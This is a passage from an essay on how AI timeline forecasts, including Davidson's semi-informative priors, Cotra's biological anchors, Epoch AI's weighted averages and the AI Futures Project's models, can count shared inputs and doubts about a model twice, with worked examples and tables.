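None of these experiments tests forecasts of a catastrophe, and some exclude anything like one by design. Tao and colleagues dropped questions with a market price below 10 percent or above 90 percent. This made their test more informative about ordinary uncertainty, but it left out the range where most estimates of AI catastrophe fall and where counting a base rate twice does the most damage. Using the price a second time worsened the Brier score of Alur and colleagues' system by only 0.004, but Brier scores barely differ between forecasts of 1 percent and 0.1 percent. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about human extinction,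 but nobody can yet score those answers.

The experiments also didn't give any participant a bottom-up model together with the history its builders had used. A market price differs from a base rate because it summarises many kinds of evidence, not only past cases. Researchers could test the effect of a shared history on ordinary events by giving several hundred people a model of monthly ransomware attacks and the past attack rate, and telling only half of them that the model's inputs came from that same record. If people double count by default, those who know where the inputs came from should move less toward the past rate. Within a year, researchers could check which group had forecast better.

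## Timeline priors and compute models that share inputs

In 2020 and 2021 Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, researchers at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published reports on when advanced AI might arrive. Cotra built a bottom-up model of the computing power needed to train it. Davidson estimated a prior, which is the forecast to start from before looking at any such model. Their forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but they explained their inputs in enough detail to show where the prior and the model overlap.

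### What 64 years without AGI are worth

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Since then, this person has heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

One answer comes from Laplace's *rule of succession*. If something has failed to happen in n trials, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed trial gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year, and about a 20 percent chance in the sixteen years to 2036. But anyone who had used the rule in 1956, before the first trial, would have put the chance of AGI at 50 percent within a year and 91 percent within ten.

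Davidson kept the structure of the rule and let the forecaster choose the starting point. The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success in the first year of trying. The number of *virtual successes*, v, controls how quickly failures lower that estimate. After n failures, the expected chance of success on the next trial is

E(p) = 1/(γ + n/v),

where γ is 1 divided by the first-trial probability. Laplace's rule is the case where γ is 2 and v is 1. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a hundred failures lower it to 1/200 when v is 1, but only to 1/110 when v is 10. Davidson preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

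He based the first-trial probability on reference classes. He considered the most informative one to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successful examples, which took a median of 75 years. To account for the failures the list left out, he assumed a 25 percent chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. He also looked at famous mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, though he doubted that solving one resembles building AGI. His preferred range for the first-trial probability was 1/1,000 to 1/100.

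The table uses one virtual success. Its last column shows the effect of lowering the forecast again because "people have been trying since 1956".

| First-trial probability | Annual chance after 64 failures | AGI by 2036 | With the 64 failures counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% | 11% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% | 6.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 1.5% | 1.4% |

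Davidson's central result from time alone was therefore about 4 percent. Counting the failures twice barely changes it, because someone who never expected quick success learns little from 64 years without success. He points out that a forecast of 1 percent requires believing that AGI was always likely to take many centuries.

A forecaster can also count the failures twice when weighting different versions of the calculation. Suppose 1/100 and 1/1,000 seem equally plausible as first-trial probabilities. The 64 years without AGI shift the weights to 39 and 61 percent, because AGI by 2020 was more likely under 1/100. Davidson warns that the initial weights must ignore the failures. A forecaster who gives 1/100 an initial weight of 39 percent because "we would have AGI by now", and then updates on the same 64 years, ends up at 29 percent.

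### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort, so Davidson also defined a trial in two other ways. One is a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers have worked on AI, and the other is a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system.

Davidson took care not to count ordinary growth in research as a new reason to expect AGI, because the technologies in his reference classes had also come from growing fields. He set the first-trial probability so that the forecast would match the calendar version if AI research had grown by 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research since 1930. Only growth above that rate raises the forecast. AI research had actually grown by about 11 percent a year, so each year counts as about two and a half of the calendar version's trials, and the forecast rises from 4 to 8 percent.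 Davidson adds that anyone whose calendar estimate already assumed unusually fast growth should give that version more weight.

The versions based on computing power gave about 15 percent. For his final estimate, he put 30 percent of the initial weight on each kind of trial and 10 percent on AGI being impossible. After updating these weights on the failed trials, he got 8 percent by 2036. More sceptical inputs gave 1 percent and more aggressive ones 18 percent. According to *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, the choice of reference classes and the upward adjustments for other kinds of trial affect the result most.

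### Biological anchors

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) introduced a model later called *biological anchors*, or Bio Anchors. The model forecasts transformative AI in three steps.

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI, by analogy with biology. One anchor is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Another is all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. The estimates run from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² arithmetic operations, and Cotra weighted the anchors to get one distribution.
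2. Estimate how much computation developers will be able to afford each year, from the price of computing, their willingness to spend, and *algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods that achieve the same result with less computation.
3. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

The median date was 2052. These steps don't obviously include a base rate for new technologies, and the calendar version of Davidson's prior supplies mostly independent information.

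### Inputs that appear in both reports

The two authors were colleagues, and Davidson used a draft of Cotra's report for the versions based on computing power.

| Shared input | Use in Cotra's model | Use in Davidson's compute versions |
|---|---|---|
| Future price of computing | When training becomes affordable | Number of trials before 2036 |
| Future spending on training | When training becomes affordable | Number of trials before 2036 |
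| Computing power of the brain | Basis for several anchors | Lifetime anchor, and a possible start date for trials |
| Computation during evolution | The highest anchor | Evolution anchor |
| A study of image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Rate of algorithmic progress | Value of research relative to computing power |

In one version, Davidson chose the first-trial probability so that AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving by the time a training run used as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years. In another, he used Cotra's estimate for evolution, 10⁴¹ operations. Together, these two versions had 25 of the 100 points of initial weight in his central estimate, and a third compute version had 5. A rough reconstruction from his published figures suggests that these 30 points supply more than half of the 8 percent. Without them, the forecast would be about 5 percent. His low estimate of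 1 percent gives them no weight, so it overlaps much less with Cotra's report than his high estimate does.

Davidson thought that the anchors departed somewhat from the spirit of his report. He included them because their results were broadly similar to those of his other compute method, which seemed to make the findings more robust. This agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one way of setting the first-trial probability. But both methods use the same forecasts of price and spending, so it isn't evidence that those forecasts are right.

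The same evidence can move two forecasts in opposite directions. The study of image classifiers found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about 5.5 times in seven years. Davidson estimated that total AI research had doubled once in that time, and concluded that one doubling of research was worth about five doublings of computing power. If the study had found faster progress, Cotra's date would have been earlier, but Davidson's probability would have fallen, because each doubling of computing power would have counted as less research. Averaging the two forecasts would therefore partly cancel an error in this study.

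Davidson also writes that he sometimes constrained his inputs using judgements about a reasonable probability of AGI by a given year. For instance, he estimated that scientific fields were trying to build about ten transformative technologies in 2020 and expected fewer than 0.5 of them to succeed within a decade, so he capped the first-trial probability at about 1/100. A reader who lowers Davidson's forecast because "transformative technologies hardly ever arrive" is counting the same consideration twice. So is a reader who lowers it because AGI requires many separate advances, since Davidson had already used that argument to justify a value as low as 1/300.

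Davidson advises readers who find Cotra's report convincing to move their probabilities toward hers. He put the probability by 2050 at 11 percent, and she put it at 47 percent. A reader who thinks her model has an even chance of being right, and would otherwise accept his figure, gets 29 percent. If half of his 11 percent came from the compute versions and the reader removed that half, the reader would get 26 percent. The advice therefore holds up fairly well despite the overlap. A reader who is fully convinced by Cotra's model should adopt her number, since Davidson offered his as a starting point that left out evidence about how AI works.

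A reviewer of Cotra's report went further and objected to averaging it with anything. The reviewer thought everyone should start with her framework, extend it where something important is missing, and adjust for what remains. This approach counts each consideration once, in a known place, but it also makes the whole forecast depend on one model's structure and inputs, including any inputs that are wrong.

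### Epoch AI's weighted average

In 2023 Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts of AGI or transformative AI, five based on models and five on people's judgement. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions were to be essentially accurate.

| Model | Average weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% |
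| Past jumps in economic growth | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Count of research insights | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Emulation of a whole human brain | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| Weighted average of these figures | | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Average that Epoch AI published | | 8% | 27% | 54% |

The last two rows differ because Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each forecast and then averaged the curves. For 2050, the biological anchors model contributes more than four fifths of the 29 percent, so the average depends mostly on one of the five models.

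Epoch AI used a linear average because each model starts from different assumptions. The overall probability is then the sum of each model's forecast times the chance that its assumptions hold. This is correct if exactly one set of assumptions holds. But biological anchors and semi-informative priors are not mutually exclusive. Someone could accept Davidson's figure as a prior and Cotra's as the posterior after more evidence, and both would be right.

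The average makes more sense if the 0.50 means an even chance that biological anchors is sound, with the other models as a fallback. The fallback should then be a forecast that still holds if biological anchors fails. Davidson's calendar version meets this condition, but his compute versions would also fail if the price and spending forecasts were wrong. Even so, removing half of his 11 percent would lower the average for 2050 by only 1.5 points.

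The weights matter much more. By the same arithmetic, one staff member's weights give 16 percent by 2050 and another's give 41 percent. The three models that Epoch AI classes as outside views together receive 0.47 of the weight on average, and including them lowers the estimate from about 46 percent, based on the other two models alone, to 29 percent. The case for this large outside-view adjustment depends on how justified the staff were in distrusting Cotra's model.

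Epoch AI kept the five judgement-based forecasts separate from the models and pooled them geometrically, because they were all-things-considered forecasts. It describes the models as roughly "prior-forming" and the judgements as "posterior-forming". Separating the groups keeps Cotra's model and her own opinion out of the same average, where they would be treated as unrelated. But a reader who averages the two groups' medians, 2089 and 2045, combines them anyway, and the separation doesn't address overlap within a group.

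### Forecasters who had read the models

Cotra's 2022 update to her own forecast had a median of 2040. She had revised, among other things, her view of how capable an AI must be to count as transformative, but Epoch AI notes that she still derived the new dates from the same model. The staff who gave more weight to biological anchors also tended to give more weight to Cotra's personal forecast.

In *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His table of reasons includes a survey of AI researchers, Cotra's biological anchors model and semi-informative priors. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, he calls biological anchors the forecast he finds most informative. Because he drew on the survey and Cotra's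 model, his numbers are unsurprisingly close to theirs and don't confirm either. Epoch AI filled in the years he hadn't given with a curve through his figures for 2060 and 2100. The curve implies 24 percent by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with "more than 10 percent" by 2036, and Epoch AI warns readers about this.

The Samotsvety forecasting team had the largest weight in the group, 0.40. Epoch AI says the team's members were selected for strong results in forecasting contests and on Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users supplied another of the five forecasts, with a weight of 0.23. Samotsvety members may well have seen the Metaculus forecast, and may even have contributed to it. Epoch AI also reports that the team's dates had moved closer largely because its members had shifted from outside-view to inside-view models. The models therefore probably influenced Samotsvety's forecast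 as well.

An illustrative recalculation for 2050 merges the sources that overlap most. It combines Samotsvety with Metaculus and Cotra with Karnofsky, and keeps a 2022 survey of AI researchers separate. The first column of weights adds up Epoch AI's weights within each merged source, the second uses only the largest of them, and the third weights all sources equally.

| Source | AGI by 2050 | Epoch AI's weights | Heaviest member's weight | Equal weights |
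|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety and Metaculus | 61% | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Cotra and Karnofsky | 53% | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 40% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Pooled forecast | | 57% | 57% | 52% |

Merging makes almost no difference in the second column. The drop to 52 percent in the third column comes mainly from quadrupling the survey's weight, which is a judgement about the survey's quality and has little to do with overlap. The groups in the table are also debatable, since the models may have influenced both merged sources.

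Overlap does far more harm when someone treats agreement between forecasts as additional evidence, and the label "prior-forming" could encourage that. Suppose a reader takes Epoch AI's model average of 27 percent by 2050 as a prior, then sees forecasts of 60 percent from Samotsvety, 63 percent from Metaculus and 60 percent from Cotra. If each had started from the 27 percent and added separate evidence, the combined forecast would be 97 percent. If they had all relied on the same evidence, it would be about 61 percent. The second figure is much closer to the truth here, because Cotra used one of the models in Epoch's average and the others could read her report and each other's forecasts.

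### Dashboards that average several platforms

Some websites now combine AGI forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and other platforms into a single date, which can look better supported than any of its sources. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of questions on prediction markets and Metaculus, found that the forecasts approximately matched. But the platforms' users can see each other's numbers and may be the same people, so the match is weak evidence that the forecasts are right.

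In an invented example, a dashboard averages three medians with equal weight and reports 2031. Two are from Metaculus, 2028 for a weaker form of AGI and 2033 for full AGI, and the third is Manifold's 2032 for full AGI. Metaculus gets two thirds of the weight only because it hosts two of the questions, and the average is not a forecast of either kind of AGI. Using only the questions about full AGI would give 2032 or 2033.

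The published range of dates can mislead more than the average does. Averaging the three forecasts would shrink the typical error by 42 percent if their errors were independent and equal in size, but by only 7 percent if those errors had a correlation of 0.8. A dashboard that narrows its range for every platform it adds therefore treats the platforms as independent. It would be safer to show each forecast beside its exact question, and to use one forecast per platform in any average.

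Questions about AGI also differ in what would settle them. Samotsvety forecast when an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell the machine from a human expert. In a comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a reader asked for forecasts of economic impact instead, because anyone could check them year by year. The reader added that economic effects would probably lag behind AI's most advanced abilities. A dashboard that combined the two kinds of question would produce a date between two different events.

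### How the forecasts have fared

In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He judged that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, and that most informed estimates now ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But he thought Cotra had been right about most of what her critics attacked. AI had improved mainly because developers used more computing power, as she expected, and her forecasts for spending and the price of computing were close.

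Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic progress. She expected it to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but later data indicated a gain of about 200 percent. She had relied mainly on the study of image classifiers but assumed slower progress than it had found. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Because of this error and smaller ones in the same direction, she projected that *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better methods, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

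The anchors mattered less. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the predicted date. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued early on that this complicated model depended on one or two inputs, and had mentioned in passing the thin evidence for algorithmic progress. A forecaster who treated the range of anchors as independent evidence would have been too confident.

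Davidson's 2021 prior had borrowed the price and spending forecasts, which held up well. In 2023 he extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The extended model kept Cotra's estimate of growth in effective compute, which was too low, so treating the two models as independent evidence would have counted the same mistake twice. When a reviewer reran the 2023 model with Epoch AI's newer figures, the date moved to 2030.

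These retrospectives also bear on Epoch AI's average. Adding the outside-view models moved the median from 2052, in Cotra's model, to 2089, but expectations have since moved earlier. The judgement group's median of 2045 now looks closer to those expectations, though the group's own forecasts have changed too. The Metaculus median, for example, went from 2039 in October 2022 to 2031 by the end of 2024. Later forecasts aren't outcomes and share many of the same sources, so they can't show how much weight the outside view deserved. The growth figures are stronger evidence because they are measurements of what happened.

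Davidson calculated that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 should fall from 8 to 4.6 percent. That drop follows from his method, which deliberately leaves out everything AI systems have learned to do. Anyone who starts from 4.6 percent today still has to add that evidence.

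## Correcting a forecast for errors in the model

Cotra's largest mistake was assuming slow algorithmic progress. A base rate for new technologies would not have exposed it, because the error was in one input of her model. Many forecasters adjust their model's output to allow for errors like this. The adjustment can be justified even when the model already includes the base rate, but forecasters can also double count their doubts about the model.

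### The chance that a model is unsound

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the correction in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). For an event X,

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound).

The first term uses the model's answer. The second uses a fallback, the probability the forecaster would give after learning that the model was seriously flawed. Ord and his co-authors were thinking of arguments that a disaster is extremely unlikely, such as the physicists' case that a particle accelerator could not destroy the Earth. Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The total risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the argument's own figure. Experts do make serious mistakes, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test overlooked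 a reaction in one form of lithium and the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the force they expected.

Now suppose a model gives a 30 percent chance of some AI disaster. The modeller thinks the model is 70 percent likely to be sound and would otherwise say 10 percent. The corrected forecast is

0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24 percent.

If a reader who trusts models only 70 percent of the time puts the published 24 percent through the formula again, the result is

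0.7 × 24 + 0.3 × 10 = 19.8 percent.

The reader now treats the model as only 49 percent likely to be sound, though nobody has found a new flaw in it. A third round of correction would give 16.9 percent, and further rounds would bring the forecast closer to 10 percent. Before applying the formula, the reader therefore needs to know whether a published number is a model's output or its author's final view.

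The correction can also raise a forecast. If the model's estimate had been 1 percent, the same correction would have raised it to 3.7 percent. Someone who cites model error only to lower alarming forecasts is applying some other belief, perhaps that disasters are rare, which the model may already include.

The formula also shows when a forecaster can use a base rate alongside a model that already includes it. The grid analyst averaged her model's 25 percent with the base rate of 10 percent. This is correct if she thinks her model has a 50 percent chance of being unsound and would fall back on the base rate if it were. She doesn't count the record twice, because it informs the model's inputs if the model is sound and the fallback if it is unsound, and only one of these can be true. But 10 percent is probably too low a fallback, because AI tools may help attackers somewhat even if the specialists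 exaggerated. A fallback of 15 percent would give 20 percent overall.

Every model has some errors, so "sound" has to mean accurate enough for the purpose. Forecasters usually have to judge how likely a model is to be sound, as Epoch AI's staff did when they gave biological anchors an average weight of 0.50.

### Estimates that someone has already moderated

In Kahneman and Tversky's example, the correction reduces an editor's first estimate of 12,000 copies to 8,800 by keeping 60 percent of its distance from the average of 4,000. If a colleague mistook the 8,800 for a first estimate and corrected it again, the forecast would fall to 6,880.

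Partial moderation is harder to spot. Suppose the editor privately estimated 12,000 but wrote 10,000 to be safe. The best forecast is still 8,800, which keeps 80 percent of the distance between 10,000 and the average. Keeping only 60 percent would give 7,600, which is too low. Whoever corrects the forecast has to know how the editor arrived at 10,000 to choose the right fraction.

Karnofsky gave a Bayesian version of this argument in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), when he was running the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was answering people who calculate how much good each charity does per dollar and give to whichever comes out highest. If both the true values and the errors in the estimates follow normal distributions, the best forecast is

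class average + k × (estimate − class average), with k = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_e²).

σ_c is the standard deviation of the true values in the class, and σ_e is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose charities of some kind average 10 units of benefit per $1,000, with a standard deviation of 5, and a rough calculation estimates 100 for one of them. If the calculation has a standard error of 50, k is about 0.01 and the forecast is 10.9. If a careful study gave the same estimate with a standard error of 5, k would be 0.5 and the forecast would be 55.

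One weakness of the argument is its assumption that benefits are normally distributed. A charity that delivers 100 units would then be 18 standard deviations above average, so its prior probability is practically zero. If benefits vary more like book sales, where a few titles far outsell the rest, a very high estimate can deserve much more trust.

A second objection, which matters more for bottom-up models, is that an estimate may already include the correction. Karnofsky says the correction applies even to unbiased estimates. In statistics, an estimate is unbiased if charities that truly deliver 20 units get estimates that average 20. A forecaster needs the reverse, that charities with an estimate of 20 deliver 20 on average. Karnofsky's correction turns the first kind of estimate into the second. If the estimators started from the class average and moved away from it only as far as their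 evidence justified, their estimate is already of the second kind, and applying k would move it too far back toward the average.

### Choosing the highest estimate

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value can mislead an analyst even when each estimate is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose three options are equally good, and an analyst's estimates of their values have independent errors with the same standard deviation. The highest estimate will on average be 0.85 standard deviations too high, so an analyst who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed.

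SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios have a similar problem. If AI increased the risk equally in all nine, and the errors were independent and equal in size, the largest estimated increase would be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. If a journalist reports only the phishing scenario because it has the largest increase, that figure is probably an overestimate. The total for all nine doesn't have this problem.

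Smith and Winkler's remedy is again to move the estimates toward an average. They also show that the optimizer's curse disappears if the estimates are already Bayesian posteriors. So the curse doesn't justify lowering a forecast that already starts from a sound prior, or one that wasn't selected for being high.

Selection can also affect who makes the forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, had a median of about 2060 for transformative AI in 2021. He was assuming that people drawn to AI safety tend to be those who expect advanced AI soon. By July 2022, AI had beaten his forecasts on two benchmarks and his median had moved to 2050. By January 2024 it was 2038. His assumption was reasonable, but he couldn't determine from it how much to discount those people's forecasts.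 Some people may also work on AI safety because they have good reasons to expect advanced AI soon, and discounting their forecasts discards those reasons.

### The first adjustment to the AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project publishes its models' outputs alongside its members' final views, so it is unusually easy to see how the members adjusted the outputs. In *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied the group's AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a *superhuman coder*. This is an AI that can do any coding the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

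They built two models. The first extends a trend in *time horizons*, measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon of one hour at 80 percent reliability means that an AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The second model predicts when AI will reach the top human level on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between those tasks and real work. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also took part. These were the median years:

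| | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | Final view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | | 2032 | 2033 |

Everyone's final forecast was later than the forecasts from their models. Lifland trusted the second model more, and its median was December 2028. He later explained that he had chosen a later date partly because the model might rest on confused thinking, use a poor framework or omit important factors, and partly because other models and rules of thumb mostly pointed to later dates. A reader who agreed with him about the errors but had already counted those other forecasts should have moved the date by less.

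### Doubts already inside the parameters

A forecaster who wants to add a year for unknown problems should first check whether the model already has an input for them. The benchmarks-and-gaps model includes a seventh gap for unknown difficulties, which Lifland gave a median of 5.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 30 months. This gap covers skills that an AI might still lack after closing the other six, but not mistakes in the equations or the code, which were a large part of his later worry. Any double counting in an adjustment of one to two years probably amounts to months.

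The other forecasters don't show a clear pattern. FutureSearch allowed 14.7 months for the unknown gap and Jurkovic allowed 3, but both adjusted their final forecasts to about a year later than the benchmarks-and-gaps model's.

The time-horizon model contains a less obvious allowance for error. METR's data showed time horizons doubling every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 on. Lifland and Jurkovic considered these and other figures and settled on 4.5 months. Like the editor who wrote down 10,000, they had already moved partway from the recent figure toward the long-run average.

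A doubling time of 4.5 months already keeps only about 70 percent of the difference between the two trends. Suppose a reader shifts it toward 7 months again because fast trends tend to slow down. Keeping 70 percent of the remaining difference gives 5.2 months. Lifland's median requirement was a time horizon of 10 working years, about 16 doublings above the 15 minutes that AI had reached. On a steady trend, the second correction would therefore delay the superhuman coder by about a year.

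Judgement also affected the date for RE-Bench. A curve fitted to past scores predicted that AI would reach the top level in 2026. Lifland thought this slightly too fast, because no new record had appeared in early 2025, and he used a range that ran to 2031. The critic titotal objected that he should have used the fitted curve. The authors replied that it is reasonable to use judgement when setting parameters. They seem right, since the lack of a new record was evidence. But a model with judgement in its parameters needs a smaller correction afterwards, and readers can allow for that only if the modellers explain each choice, as they did here.

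No choice of parameters would have covered the errors that people found in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. In May 2025 Lifland made seven changes to the model after suggestions from Peter Johnson, and five moved the forecast date later. The largest delay, eight months, came from accounting for software research getting harder over time. Together the seven changes moved the median from December 2028 to March 2030. The group also found a coding mistake that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way and made the median about nine months too early.

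The revised model gave almost the same date that Lifland had chosen by intuition, 2030. If his date already allowed for mistakes of this size, finding them was no reason to change it. By July 2025, however, he had moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections. Some of this shift may be double counting, if he allowed for the same mistakes first as unknown errors and then as known ones. But he also had other reasons, including evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and someone who has just found seven things to fix may reasonably expect to find more.

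### The second adjustment

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with a new one. Its main milestone was the *automated coder*, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This milestone is similar to the superhuman coder but somewhat less demanding. With Lifland's parameters, the model's median was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown limitations and mistakes and because developers might run short of training data.

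He wrote that he wanted to allow less for unknown mistakes this time because the group had tested the new model much more thoroughly. Each adjustment added about a year and a half, if "2030" in the first forecast means the middle of that year. But the second also covered the data problem, and because the forecast was longer, it lengthened the remaining time by roughly 30 percent, compared with 40 percent before.

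Lifland also supported the second adjustment with the apparent success of the first. He was glad he had forecast a superhuman coder in 2030 rather than December 2028, because 2030 now looked more accurate. But events had not yet tested either date. His views had changed, largely through work on the new model. If he then moved the new model's output later because the old adjustment had "worked", he was using the new model to justify a correction to its own output.

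The new model runs many simulations with different parameter values, so its forecasts span a wide range. With Lifland's parameters, it gave a 10 percent chance that coding would not be automated by 2062. That range reflects uncertainty about the parameter values but not about the assumptions that every simulation shares. One of those assumptions is that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, so the parameter ranges did not account for Lifland's concern about data.

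The trend in METR's time horizons may already partly reflect the difficulty of finding data. AI companies also had to find data during the years METR measured, and any difficulty they had would have slowed the measured growth. Extending the trend assumes that data will be about as hard to find as before, so only a worsening shortage would justify a later forecast date.

Lifland corrected later stages of the forecast in the opposite direction. His final median for *top-expert-dominating AI*, the group's term for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was about a year and a half earlier than the model's. The model left out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could speed up progress. This correction is easier to check for double counting than an allowance for unknown mistakes, because if the group adds chip production to the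 model, it will be clear which adjustment to remove.

### When an adjustment becomes an input

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project left AI companies' revenue out of its model but gave it some weight in its final views. Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, noted that if the revenue trend continued, AI would make up most of the world economy by the early 2030s. In its August 2026 update, the group added revenue to the model as one of three ways to estimate when coding would be automated.

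| Method | What it extends | What the forecaster must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of coding tasks that AI can complete | The length that means full automation, and whether growth speeds up |
| Coding uplift | How much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies | Today's speedup and how fast it grows |
| Revenue | Yearly revenue of the leading AI company | The revenue that means full automation, and future growth |

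After that, anyone who adjusted the model's date because of revenue would have counted revenue twice. Lifland and Kokotajlo don't seem to have done this, since neither listed revenue among the reasons for his August adjustments.

Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters used median growth rates of five to seven times a year because they expected a slowdown. A reader who lowered the forecast because no company can keep multiplying its revenue by ten every year would count that slowdown twice.

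Brendan Halstead, another member, considered a similar question about the uplift method. He thought AI's poor judgement and alignment problems might become the main obstacle to automating coding. But he wrote that this "should already be priced into the uplift trend", because such problems had already limited how much AI helped engineers. He added that the trend would miss them if technical skill is of little use without good judgement and judgement improves more slowly, since growth could then slow once judgement becomes the limit.

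In the group's simplest calculation, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the speedup minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of twenty. The speedup minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If a reader lengthens the doubling time to six months because AI has poor judgement, the date moves to about September 2028. But if AI's judgement is holding engineers back no more than before, those four extra months count the problem twice.

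Halstead also reduced the model's overall confidence, lowering the chance of an automated coder from 70 to 60 percent by January 2030 and from almost 90 to 80 percent by January 2035. Under the formula for unsound models, these cuts would be right if he thought the model was 80 percent likely to be sound and, if it was unsound, put the chances at 20 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2035. If he thought the model was more than 86 percent likely to be sound, the formula would give more than 60 percent for 2030, even if he put the chance at zero when the model was unsound.

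### Three methods that agree

With Kokotajlo's parameters, the three methods gave nearly the same date. He was struck that they had done so "independently" and became slightly more confident in the forecast. He used "independently" to mean that he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied. So he didn't deliberately make the dates match, but the methods still have a good deal in common.

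- All three use the same forecasts of computing power and research staff. Halstead called these inputs rough and noted that nobody had updated them since December.
- All three use the same equations for how AI speeds up its own development.
- They measure AI progress on the same scale, which the group ties to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.
- The uplift and revenue methods both draw heavily on one company, Anthropic, through surveys of its staff and its sales.
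- Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all three. He also took his five-month doubling time partly from the opinions of Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

The three methods also rely on some separate guesses. A flaw in METR's tasks would not affect the revenue method, and a poor guess about the revenue of a company with an automated coder would not affect the uplift method. The methods' agreement is therefore some evidence that none of these guesses is far off, but it is not evidence that the shared forecast of computing power is right. If the methods' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the three would count as about 1.15 independent methods, so even a slight increase in confidence needed a good reason.

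The AI Futures Project called the agreement somewhat encouraging but cautioned that its members might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose the parameters. They had tried to choose them without first looking at the results, but Lifland saw the output of the simplified uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters.

As a fourth method, Kokotajlo compared real progress with the AI 2027 scenario, in which coding is automated about 1.75 years after April 2025. At 75 percent of the scenario's speed, this would take 2.33 years, until mid-2027. At 60 percent, it would take until early 2028, which he saw as another case of agreement. But his actual estimate was 75 percent, which gives a date almost a year earlier than his uplift calculation. The comparison also overlaps with the uplift method, since uplift is one of its measures of progress. This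 overlap hardly matters, because he moved his median by only one month in response to the comparison.

Before August, it was also unclear whether the forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. The group's supplementary material implied that they did, but some members had assumed the opposite. A reader who added two years for regulation could not have known whether this was double counting. The group now forecasts what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible, so a reader can add such a delay without counting it twice.

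### The November 2026 forecast

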